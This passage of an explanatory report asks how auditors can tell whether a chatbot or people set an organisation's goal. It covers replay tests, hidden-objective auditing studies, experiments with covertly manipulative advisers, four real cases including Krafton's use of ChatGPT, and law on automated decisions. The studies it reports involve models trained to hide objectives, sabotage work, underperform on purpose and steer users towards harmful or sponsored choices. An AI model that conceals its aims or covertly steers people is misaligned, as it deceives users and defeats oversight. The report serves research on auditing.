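The last row could mean that both models have the same leaning, as most did in the strategic-advice study, or that the sales figures in the prompt make a premium range the obvious choice. It could also mean that the request and the bonus scheme are each enough to produce the recommendation, so changing only one makes no difference. To test the last explanation, the auditor should also reverse the aim and remove the bonuses in the same run. If the count stays high, the auditor should then replace the sales figures with ones that favor cheap food.

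*BiasLab* (2026) similarly uses opposite framings to test models' advice on workplace questions. The advice uniformly favored using AI in hiring, so the paper warns organizations not to rely on a model's opinion about whether to do so. An auditor should be equally wary of the chatbot's answer when asking whether it influenced the board.

Random variation makes replay harder. A chatbot normally chooses its words partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, where it should always choose the most likely word, *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for one model and 9% for another, though the outputs shared most of their words. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026) attributes such differences to how graphics chips do arithmetic. According to *Beyond Reproducibility*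 (2026), this effect is negligible when a model is nearly certain of the next word but significant when the word's probability is between 0.2 and 0.8, so close choices are the hardest to replay.

The number of runs also matters. If the chatbot's true rate of recommending premium is 50%, 100 runs will usually produce between 40 and 60 premium recommendations, while 20 runs could easily produce anywhere from 6 to 14. A fall from 55 to 48 in 100 runs is therefore weak evidence of a real change. The board also saw only one reply, so if 60 of 100 replays favor a premium range, the chain could easily have received different advice on another day.

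The auditor has a bigger problem if the provider has since updated the model, which *Beyond Memorization* (2026) warns can happen without documentation. A record of the model's name may not identify the version. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) logged both the name it requested and the name returned for each of several models. For one model, both names were "mistral-large-latest", so an auditor couldn't tell from them a year later which version had answered.

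If the provider has retired the version that advised the board, the auditor can test its successor, but the successor may have gained or lost the leaning. The chain could avoid this problem by rerunning its most important prompts within days of the vote. It could also plan with a model whose files it can download and keep.

### Does the AI weigh things as the organization does?

A chatbot may recommend what the chain would have chosen anyway, but for reasons that the chain would reject. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, measure this by describing each case as a list of cues, such as the length of a loan. From past decisions, they estimate how much weight the organization gave to each cue. They then have a model decide the same cases, estimate its weights and compare the two lists using cosine similarity:

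similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The result is 1 if the two lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites. Suppose the supermarket's past product choices give low prices a weight of 3 and quality a weight of 1, while the chatbot's choices give them weights of 1 and 3. The similarity is (3 × 1 + 1 × 3) / (√10 × √10), or 0.6.

Weller and Barkett first used 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, which they described with 45 yes-or-no cues. Ten models scored between −0.21 and 0.84, and neither a model's price nor its general ability predicted its score. Models that weighed the cues more like the court did also matched its decisions more often. Telling a model how the court had weighed the cues greatly helped some of the worst performers. The lowest scorer, GPT-5.4-nano, rose from −0.21 to about 0.70.

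Their other test used consumer credit decisions in Germany, from a dataset published in 1994. The five models they tested scored between −0.25 and 0.06, and were right only 44% to 54% of the time on a sample with equal numbers of good and bad risks. Yet one model rated 5.5% of applicants as good risks and another 68%, a difference the accuracy figures don't show. Telling the models the lender's policy raised no score above 0.21. The models then gave more weight to legitimate cues such as the applicant's checking account, but not to sex and marital status or to being a foreign worker, which the lender had also used. Weller and Barkett can't yet tell whether developers trained the models to resist such discrimination or the models are bad at adopting any unfamiliar policy.

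The models' accounts of their reasoning were unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but that status had little effect on its decisions. An auditor should therefore estimate how much weight a chatbot gives each factor from what it recommends rather than from the reasons it gives.

The method covers only the cues that researchers think to include and misses cues that matter only in combination. GPT-5.4-mini got the highest score on the court cases, but it had also coded them, which may have inflated its score. Two organizations are too few to show what is typical, but the supermarket has thousands of product choices to analyze. If its buyers' weights moved from 3 and 1 towards the chatbot's 1 and 3 after they began using it, that would be better evidence of influence than a single premium strategy.

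### Searching for a hidden objective

Replay tests a suspicion the auditor already has. To learn whether auditors can find an objective they don't suspect, researchers plant one in a model and ask others to look for it.

Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the program that scores answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three could examine the model's inner workings and training data, whereas the fourth could only send it prompts. The supermarket's auditor would normally be limited to prompts too.

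People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents to take their place. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Tools for examining the model's inner workings and searching its training data were key. In one run, an agent found that the model recommended bottled water too often. Anthropic developed and tested the agents on the same model, so they may do worse on others.

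Each of the 56 models in AuditBench has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as subtle self-promotion or a secret preference for Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess these behaviors. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any was right. Using ordinary chat, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. With the best additional tool, which generates many varied texts for the model to continue, it succeeded 58% of the time. On the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

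Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained an add-on that makes a model describe behaviors it has learned (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026). An investigator using the add-on succeeded on 59% of the AuditBench benchmark, compared with 53% for the next-best method in the paper. Sheshadri and colleagues had already reported 58%, so the improvement may be small. On a replica of Anthropic's 2025 model, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 related behaviors but never the objective behind them. An auditor could likewise learn that a chatbot favors expensive bread, cheese and sauces without learning why.

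The add-on also raises false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8% of responses from comparison models without that training. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) presents a newer method that can reveal a planted behavior even when the auditor doesn't know what triggers it. Nobody has yet compared this method with the others.

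Human auditors still seem to catch sabotage that an AI agent's summary misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor worked with an AI agent that produced about 2,100 test conversations, and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual conversations, but lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of them. The test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did.

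In all these studies, researchers planted the behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues think such behaviors may be easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely in training. But they also found that checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of the right one, and the supermarket's auditor already has the hypothesis that the chatbot favors premium goods.

### Do advisers with concealed aims change people's choices?

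In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an AI. Some got a neutral adviser, and others got one instructed to steer them covertly towards a harmful option. In emotional decisions, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases with the manipulative adviser and 12.8% with the neutral one. The paper gives two sets of figures for financial decisions, but the gap is more than 25 percentage points in both. Giving the manipulative adviser a list of established psychological tactics made little difference.

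In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants each picked an e-book that they would actually receive, without knowing that the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalog as sponsored.

| How participants chose | Share who picked a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
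| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them and hide it | 40.7% |

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot wrote about them. Fewer than one in four people noticed any bias when they talked to the promoting chatbot without a warning. The supermarket's directors might therefore honestly tell an auditor that the advice had seemed neutral.

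The warning and labels made no statistically significant difference, but more specific warnings may work better. Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some participants saw on-screen warnings that named the manipulative tactics in the chatbot's replies and the aims these might serve. Those participants' beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the other participants' did. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because one measured choices and the other measured beliefs.

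In all three experiments, the researchers explicitly instructed the AI to steer people. A leaning learned from training text might have a weaker effect. The participants also decided alone, while a board can argue about the advice. The experiments show that an adviser's concealed aim can become a person's choice, but they don't measure how often this happens in companies.

### From the model to the decision

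Even if replay shows that the chatbot recommends premium goods to every grocer, this board may have ignored the advice, or the founder may have persuaded the directors beforehand. In Maier and colleagues' donation experiment, for example, the chatbot's advice had no detectable effect on what people gave. Unlike Salvi and colleagues' participants, those people had been assured that the study involved no deception.

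An auditor also can't tell from a chat log whether the AI changed a user's beliefs, even if the log is full of flattery. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) measured people's beliefs before and after 1,035 conversations with an AI, which had a hidden incentive in some of them. Existing methods for detecting manipulation didn't predict how much people's beliefs changed.

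An average effect doesn't show which individuals were influenced. The difference between 61.2% and 26.8% in the e-book experiment suggests that at least 34 of every 61 people who picked a sponsored book did so because of the promotion. To find out whether the supermarket's directors were persuaded or would have made the same choice anyway, an auditor would need evidence about the directors, such as what they wanted before they read the plan.

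A clean result also doesn't rule out a hidden leaning, because a leaning may appear only in certain conversations. In one AuditBench behavior, the AI gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely found this through ordinary chat. Suppose one chatbot in ten has a hidden leaning and an audit detects 58% of such chatbots with no false alarms. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden leaning from 10% to about 4.5%.

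Testing more prompts improves coverage only slowly. Ten wordings, ten company descriptions and ten sets of sales figures make 1,000 combinations, or 100,000 runs if the auditor repeats each 100 times. Those runs could still miss a preference for premium food that appears only when a prompt mentions a founder who loves to cook. Untested prompts matter most to someone deciding whether to trust the chatbot in future. To explain a past decision, the auditor mainly needs to test the prompts the chain sent, so a missing chat log may be a bigger problem than untested prompts.

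## What do documented cases show about who set the goal?

The supermarket chain is invented, so we can stipulate what its founder wanted and what a different chatbot would have recommended. In real organizations, outsiders usually learn about an AI's part in a decision only when somebody sues, leaks documents or testifies. Four cases, involving a games publisher, landlords, a health insurer and a US government agency, are documented well enough to ask who first wanted the outcome, what incentive was in force, what the AI contributed, who approved the result and what evidence could settle the matter.

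### A publisher that didn't want to pay

The fullest record comes from a dispute between Krafton, a South Korean games company, and the former owners of Unknown Worlds, the studio that made the game *Subnautica*. Vice Chancellor Will of the Delaware Court of Chancery decided the first phase in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* (2026), after a three-day trial with 1,538 exhibits.

Krafton bought the studio in 2021 for $500 million plus an earnout, a later payment that depended on the studio's results. Krafton owed the sellers $3.12 for every dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, up to a maximum of $250 million at about $150 million of revenue. The contract left the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of the studio, including its release dates. Krafton could fire them only for cause, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

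The earnout formula gave Krafton a reason to delay new games whoever was in charge. When revenue during the earnout period was between $69.8 million and $150 million, each extra dollar brought Krafton at most a dollar and cost it $3.12. An expert witness testified that the sellers' main protection against this incentive was their control of the studio.

In May 2025, the studio was planning to release an early version of *Subnautica 2* on August 14. Krafton's finance team forecast an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million if the game did very well. Krafton valued the whole studio at about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition and thought the company had overpaid. He feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". On May 20 he told Cleveland that the payment could reduce the studio's book value, which he would have to answer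 for, and asked whether they needed to rush the release. A week later, some Krafton executives said the game wasn't ready. A Krafton employee who worked with the studio told a colleague he was starting to think people were looking for excuses not to pay.

Kim began to consider firing the three leaders. On June 2, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned him that if Krafton fired them for cause, it would probably still owe the earnout and might face a lawsuit and reputational damage. Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which responded that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". He complained to Park that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around".

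He kept asking, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force called Project X to negotiate a deal on the earnout or else take over the studio. ChatGPT also wrote him a strategy in case there was no deal, and he shared it with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of ChatGPT's recommendations over the next month.

| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
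|---|---|
| Present the dispute as protecting quality and fans' trust | Posted a message to fans on the studio's websites on June 12, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game again |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Took control of the game's page on Steam, the largest online store for the studio's games, so the studio couldn't release it |
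| Prepare materials for a legal defense | Sent the founders a legal letter on June 10 and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |
| Offer key staff reasons to stay and line up replacements | No retention offers appear in the opinion |
| Combine hard and soft approaches | Negotiated a possible buyout while keeping control of Steam |

The negotiations stalled. On June 27, Yoon wrote to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover", and Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1, Krafton fired Cleveland, McGuire and Gill. The only reason it gave was that they planned to release the game too early. It also removed them from the studio's board, and the new board barred anyone from releasing the game without its approval.

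Fortis Advisors, which represented the sellers, sued nine days later. Krafton then dropped its original reason and accused the three of hiding the founders' reduced roles and of downloading company files. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known about the reduced roles for months, and although the downloads were wrong, the three had been trying to protect the studio's work. She found that Krafton's "true focus in June 2025 was avoiding its financial exposure". She reinstated Gill and extended the earnout deadline by 258 days.

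### Was the aim Kim's and the plan ChatGPT's?

The evidence for the first half of this reading is strong. Kim regretted the deal, worried about his reputation and considered firing the studio's leaders before the first exchange with ChatGPT that the opinion describes. ChatGPT's answer in that exchange was discouraging. A different model might have given him a different plan, but it probably would not have made him want to pay.

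The earnout formula might explain the aim just as well, since it would have tempted anyone running Krafton, but it didn't determine the choice by itself. Park worked for the same company under the same contract and warned against the dismissals, and Krafton's creative director favored releasing the early version that year. The formula probably affected Kim more than his colleagues because he had led the acquisition, so his own motive is hard to separate from the company's.

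The second half of the reading is weaker. Krafton's most important step was firing the three leaders, which Kim had considered before he asked ChatGPT about the earnout. The summary of ChatGPT's strategy that Will quotes doesn't recommend firing them. Yoon had circulated a draft of an announcement for fans by June 4, and the opinion gives no exact date for the strategy, so Krafton may have started its public campaign without it. Companies in contract disputes often collect evidence and send legal letters anyway. The clearest signs of ChatGPT's influence are the task force, which Kim set up at its suggestion, and the seizure of the Steam page, though someone at Krafton might have thought of using Steam without ChatGPT.

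ChatGPT may also have influenced the aims. Kim at first wanted to avoid a payment, but by late June his staff were working toward a takeover. If ChatGPT first suggested taking control of the studio, it supplied Project X with a goal, although for Kim the takeover was only a means. It may also have encouraged him to continue after Park's warning. In that case the aim was his, but he might have given it up without the chatbot.

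The chat logs could help settle both questions, but Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ones, including the conversation about canceling the earnout. Much of what we know about ChatGPT's advice comes from messages he sent passing it on to colleagues, so any advice he kept to himself is missing. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* notes that conversations with AI can become evidence, which may tempt other executives to delete their logs.

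*Subnautica 2* came out in May 2026 and sold more than four million copies in its first week, according to GamesRadar+'s *Subnautica 2 devs win*. The two sides settled on July 1. Krafton agreed to pay bonuses to all of the studio's current employees in three annual installments, and Gill agreed to leave (Zwiezen, 2026, *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled*). Gill said the team would receive "significantly more" than under the original deal. Krafton didn't disclose the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*).

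The parties settled before Will decided the legal question closest to attribution, which was whether Krafton had broken its promise not to take any action whose primary business purpose was to deprive the sellers of the earnout. She had postponed that question until the second phase, but her findings about Krafton's motives suggest an answer.

### Software that recommends rents

RealPage sells software that recommends apartment rents, which landlords can accept or change. The US Department of Justice sued the company in August 2024 and added six property management companies as defendants in January 2025. The department alleged that RealPage and the landlords broke competition law by sharing private data and using software that aligned their prices. RealPage denies breaking the law. It reached a proposed settlement in November 2025 without admitting wrongdoing or paying damages, as Newsday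 reported, so a court hasn't tested most of the following claims at trial.

Landlords had a reason to want higher rents long before they had pricing software. According to the Department of Justice, a RealPage executive told a landlord that competitors' data could show when it "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". Another landlord allegedly said of the product, "That's classic price fixing". If these remarks are accurate, some of those involved wanted higher rents and understood how the software could help. The executive's example resembles a replay because it compares the recommendation for one landlord on one day with and without competitors' data, which account for $40 of the $50 increase.

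The software itself allegedly skewed rent recommendations upward. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes a "hard floor" and a "soft ceiling", both based on competitors' data. Suppose the floor is $1,400, the ceiling is $1,600, and the model's unadjusted prices for two apartments are $1,350 and $1,650. The software would raise the first price to $1,400 but could leave the second at $1,650. In that case, the average recommendation would rise from $1,500 to $1,525, even though the unadjusted prices were equally far outside the range.

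A landlord who accepted every recommendation would charge more because of a rule that RealPage's designers, rather than anyone at the landlord's company, had written. An auditor who examined only the landlord might overlook RealPage and call the higher rents AI-originated.

It is less clear how much the recommendations changed what landlords charged. In 2022, the reporter Heather Vogell wrote that landlords adopted as many as 90% of the recommended rents, according to former RealPage employees. RealPage has disputed such figures and put acceptance for new leases at around half. Neither number directly measures influence, because a landlord may accept a rent they would have charged anyway, or reject a recommendation but still move most of the way towards it.

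The Justice Department also alleged that RealPage pressured landlords to accept its rent recommendations. Its software had an auto-accept feature, and RealPage employed pricing advisors who worked with landlords. The department says that executives at two competing property managers took part in a RealPage user group that discussed how often landlords accepted the recommendations, and that a third company, Greystar, gave one of the two its standard auto-accept settings. With auto-accept, a person approves a rule once, and the software can then apply thousands of rents. An auditor would learn more from who chose the settings than from who approved any particular rent.

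The proposed settlement would change several of these features:

- RealPage couldn't require landlords to accept recommendations, reward them for doing so or prevent them from overriding a price.
- Each landlord would have to choose its own auto-accept settings.
- Limits on price increases and decreases would have to be symmetrical, and landlords would set them.
- With limited exceptions, the software couldn't use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could train its models only on private data that was at least 12 months old and didn't come from active leases.

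The settlement, which a judge has to approve, would last seven years, although the government could end it after four. An outside monitor would check compliance for three years.

These changes might help researchers measure the software's influence. If RealPage's customers began to raise rents more slowly than similar landlords once the software stopped using competitors' data, the data had probably been pushing rents up. But RealPage told RISMedia (2025) that it had "already made or planned" the changes, so they would first have to find out when each one took effect.

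### Predictions that became targets

naviHealth, part of the US health company UnitedHealth, helps to manage care for older patients who leave the hospital but still need a nursing home or rehabilitation. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares each patient with earlier ones and predicts how many days of care they will need. Many of these patients belong to private Medicare plans, for which the government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member. Shorter stays therefore save the insurer money, with or without an algorithm.

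Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT, investigated naviHealth in 2023 using internal documents and interviews with former employees. They reported that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted number of days, down from 3% the year before. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth replied that the prediction tool is a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions, which it says depend on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan.

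If the reporting is right, this case shows how an AI's output can become an institutional incentive. A prediction that a patient will need 17 days becomes a goal when managers judge employees by how closely the patient's stay matches it. The insurer's finances explain why it wanted shorter stays, and its managers chose the target, but the algorithm supplied the number for each patient. If a different algorithm had predicted 20 days, the employee would have aimed for 20.

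This makes human approval hard to interpret. Medical directors may have reviewed the denials, as UnitedHealth says, but the employees who prepared the cases had reason to agree with the prediction. A close match between predicted and actual stays could mean that the algorithm was accurate or that employees made it look accurate.

Comparing patients' stays before and after managers tightened the target from 3% to 1% would be a way to tell these explanations apart. If the algorithm and the patients did not change but actual stays moved closer to the predictions, the target was probably responsible. An outsider would need patient-level records from both periods.

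The public evidence is less direct. Staff of a US Senate subcommittee reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this type of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but other policies may also have changed in that period. Patients' families who sued in 2023 allege that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed. That isn't the algorithm's error rate, because few patients appeal and those who do may have the strongest cases. In February 2025, a federal judge let the breach of contract claims continue and dismissed most of the others, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

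### Sorting grants with ChatGPT

The National Endowment for the Humanities is a US agency that funds scholars, libraries and museums. In April 2025 it canceled more than 1,400 grants, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, which sued to restore them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting initiative, looked for grants that conflicted with President Trump's executive orders on gender identity and on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The lead DOGE staff admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT to search for grants related in any way to DEI.

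The aim clearly existed before the search. A letter canceling one grant said that the NEH was redirecting its funding "in furtherance of the President's agenda", according to PBS. But Congress was also a human principal. It had created the agency for its own purpose, and Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations were contrary to that purpose. She also found that they violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. An auditor who traced the aim to a person would therefore still have to ask whether that person was entitled to set it.

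The NEH's chair signed the notices, but McMahon concluded that DOGE staff had made the decisions without authority (Katersky and Charalambous, 2026, *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'*). The signature on a notice is therefore weak evidence of who made the decision. The NEH usually sought several independent opinions before awarding a grant. According to the American Historical Association's *Statement of undisputed material facts* (2026), outside experts, program officers and an advisory council all reviewed applications. The agency canceled grants only in limited circumstances, such as when recipients broke the terms, and had never before canceled hundreds at once. The association is a plaintiff, but its statement cites sworn testimony by agency officials.

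It is unclear how much difference ChatGPT made. The judge wrote that only about 40 grants from the Biden administration survived, according to PBS. If DOGE staff intended to cancel almost everything from those years, ChatGPT's answers may have provided reasons for the cuts without changing which grants they cut. But ChatGPT may also have flagged almost everything because the staff asked such a broad question. A history of a women's college, for example, is related in some way to gender, whatever its author concludes. In that case, the wording of the question influenced the result more than the model's leanings did.

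An auditor could investigate this by comparing ChatGPT's answer, the judgment of NEH staff and the final decision for each grant. In a press release reposted by KBEW 98 Country, the plaintiffs say that DOGE canceled some grants that NEH staff had concluded didn't conflict with the new policies. If ChatGPT flagged those grants, it may have influenced the decisions. If it cleared them, DOGE staff overrode both ChatGPT and NEH staff. The auditor could also rerun the same question on the grant descriptions with several models, which would be easier than replaying Kim's conversations because there are more than a thousand grants and each gets a separate answer.

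The people involved may have left fewer records of their own reasons. The plaintiffs say that DOGE and NEH staff violated federal records law by discussing the process on Signal, a private messaging app. McMahon ruled without a trial, so the witnesses didn't testify before her in person. Their depositions are strong evidence that they used ChatGPT but can't show what the staff would have canceled without it.

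### Comparing the four cases

In each case, the main aim seems to have come from people or existing incentives. AI contributed tactics at Krafton, prices for landlords, numerical targets at naviHealth and a way of sorting grants at the NEH.

| Case | Source of the aim | Source of the plan | Who approved it | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krafton | The chief executive, under pressure from the earnout formula | Partly ChatGPT, partly Krafton's executives | The chief executive | Strong on motive after a trial, weaker on ChatGPT's part because of deleted logs |
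| RealPage | Landlords and RealPage, which allegedly wanted higher rents | Software following rules that RealPage designed | Landlords, sometimes through auto-accept | Official allegations and a proposed settlement, but no trial findings |
| naviHealth | The insurer's financial incentive and managers' targets, as reported | The algorithm's predicted lengths of stay | Medical directors, according to UnitedHealth | Internal documents and former employees' accounts, which the company disputes |
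| Humanities grants | The president's executive orders | DOGE staff, using ChatGPT to search | The agency's chair, although DOGE staff made the decisions | Strong on who decided, weak on how much ChatGPT changed |

None of these cases resembles the version of the supermarket example in which executives ask for a repainting schedule and the chatbot proposes a premium range. We lack a well-documented case in which leaders did not already want an outcome, no incentive favored it, and an AI's own leaning supplied the goal. Such cases may be rare, but we would probably have trouble finding them even if they were common, because three of these four records come mainly from lawsuits and the fourth comes partly from one.

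People sue only when they believe they have been harmed and know whom to blame. The sellers of Unknown Worlds lost control of their studio and could point to Kim, who stood to save his company almost $200 million. Shoppers who miss the supermarket's cheap pasta sauce can go elsewhere. The supermarket's shareholders may never learn that a chatbot suggested the change, and nobody has a reason to sue if the premium range makes money.

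Courts also look for particular kinds of evidence. Will had to decide whether Krafton had a valid reason to fire three people, so the ChatGPT conversations mattered mainly as evidence of Kim's purpose. She did not need to find out whether another model would have given different advice. The plaintiffs had little reason to ask either, since proof that the idea for the takeover came from the chatbot might have made Kim look less responsible. Lawyers looking for a human motive will often find one, and may then stop looking for other sources of the goal.

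Suppose, for illustration, that AI-originated goals and human goals pursued with an AI's help are equally common, but a human goal is ten times as likely to lead to a well-documented lawsuit. Ten out of every 11 documented cases would then involve a human goal. If we picked four of those cases at random, the chance that all four involved human goals would be (10/11)⁴, or about 68%. Finding four human goals in four cases is therefore weak evidence that AI-originated goals are rare.

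The missing cases are more likely to be found in organizations that examine their own decisions before anyone complains. A chain that keeps its prompts, records what its directors wanted beforehand and replays the chatbot's advice could discover an AI-originated goal that would never lead to a court case. But it would have little reason to publish the result, especially if the goal was a bad one.

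## How does the law decide whether a person or a machine made a decision?

Several laws give people extra rights when a machine makes a decision, so courts and regulators sometimes have to determine whether a person or a machine made a particular one. They rarely need to know where an organization's goal came from.

Suppose a lender's software scores every loan applicant, and loan officers, who follow the score 97% of the time, then approve or refuse each loan. Whether the law counts this as a machine's decision depends on where the applicant lives.

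### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorizes, or to which the person has explicitly consented. If "solely" is read narrowly, a lender that uses software to score loan applicants could avoid the rule by having an officer click a button after each score.

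In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. A woman known as OQ had been refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it called the weighting a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused loans "in almost all cases" when the score was too low.

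This reasoning made the question whether the score was automated, rather than whether the bank's decision was. SCHUFA's software had produced the score automatically, so it didn't matter that people at the bank acted on it afterwards. The bank's reliance on the score mattered only for whether the score significantly affected OQ. In effect, the judges looked at the score's influence in practice rather than the bank's formal authority to decide. They also wanted to close a gap in which SCHUFA could explain the score but had no duty to, while the bank might have a duty to explain it but couldn't.

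The lender's 97% doesn't show whether its officers rely on the score this heavily. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 have low scores, and the officers override the score 30 times. If they override it only to approve people with low scores, they refuse 170 of the 200, or 85%. If they override it only to refuse people with high scores, they refuse all 200. A court would therefore need the refusal rate for people with low scores. The lender would also have a better argument if it calculated its own scores, because the ruling was about a score from another company.

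Article 22 could still change. The European Commission has proposed moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* notes that an early compromise draft among EU countries dropped that change. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the countries settled their position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate, so the existing wording remains the law.

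### The right to an explanation of the AI's role

Article 86 of the EU AI Act comes closer to what an auditor wants to know, because it lets people ask an organization for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision about them, and for the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The AI need not have made the decision alone, so a refused applicant could ask about the AI's score even if the officers often overrode it.

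The lender might reply that its officers "consider the score alongside the application". This would be true, but the applicant still would not know whether the score made any difference. A more useful explanation would include how often officers refuse people with similar scores.

It is also unclear whether applicants can use this right yet. Article 86's start date is August 2, 2026, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) explains that the July amendments did not change the dates of obligations they didn't address. But the European Union postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that software for judging people's creditworthiness belongs in this category, whose rules start on December 2, 2027. Until then, the lender could argue that no system is formally high-risk and that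 Article 86 therefore covers nothing.

### What the human reviewer has to do

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22. Under Part 5 of the Act, *Data protection and privacy*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The new rules took effect on February 5, 2026, and *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) describes them as more permissive. They mostly allow automated decisions with safeguards, whereas the old rules prohibited them with exceptions.

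The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what makes human involvement "meaningful" in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Reviewers should understand the system and its limits, consider the relevant data, and have both the authority and a real opportunity to change the outcome. They should do this for every decision before it takes effect, and the organization should record how they were involved. Spot checks aren't enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

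By these criteria, agreeing with a score 97% of the time is not a problem in itself, because officers who read every file may agree with a good score nearly every time. But an officer who clears 120 applications an hour spends 30 seconds on each on average, and the lender will struggle to show that the officer considered much besides the score. The statute also requires the lender to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which includes credit scoring. The ICO (2026) reports evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

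California's test is similar. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* quotes the definition, which covers software that handles personal data to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Leaving aside exemptions for financial companies, the lender can avoid the rules by training its officers and giving them real discretion, even if they still follow the score 97% of the time. The regulations took effect on January 1, 2026, but businesses already using such technology have until January 1, 2027, to comply with this part.

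### Whether the score changes the outcome

Colorado's new law instead applies when software "materially influences" an important decision about a person, in areas such as lending and employment. According to ZwillGen, this means that the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and "actually affects the outcome", for example by providing a score or recommendation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI Act with this law on May 14, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it.

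This resembles the removal test. The lender could have its officers judge a sample of applications without seeing the scores. If their decisions match the score in 90% of cases when they can't see it and 97% when they can, seeing the score changes at least seven decisions in every 100. The lender might still argue that the score didn't affect the outcome for a particular applicant whose debts would have led any officer to refuse the loan. The quoted wording doesn't settle whether influence on the lender's decisions in general is enough.

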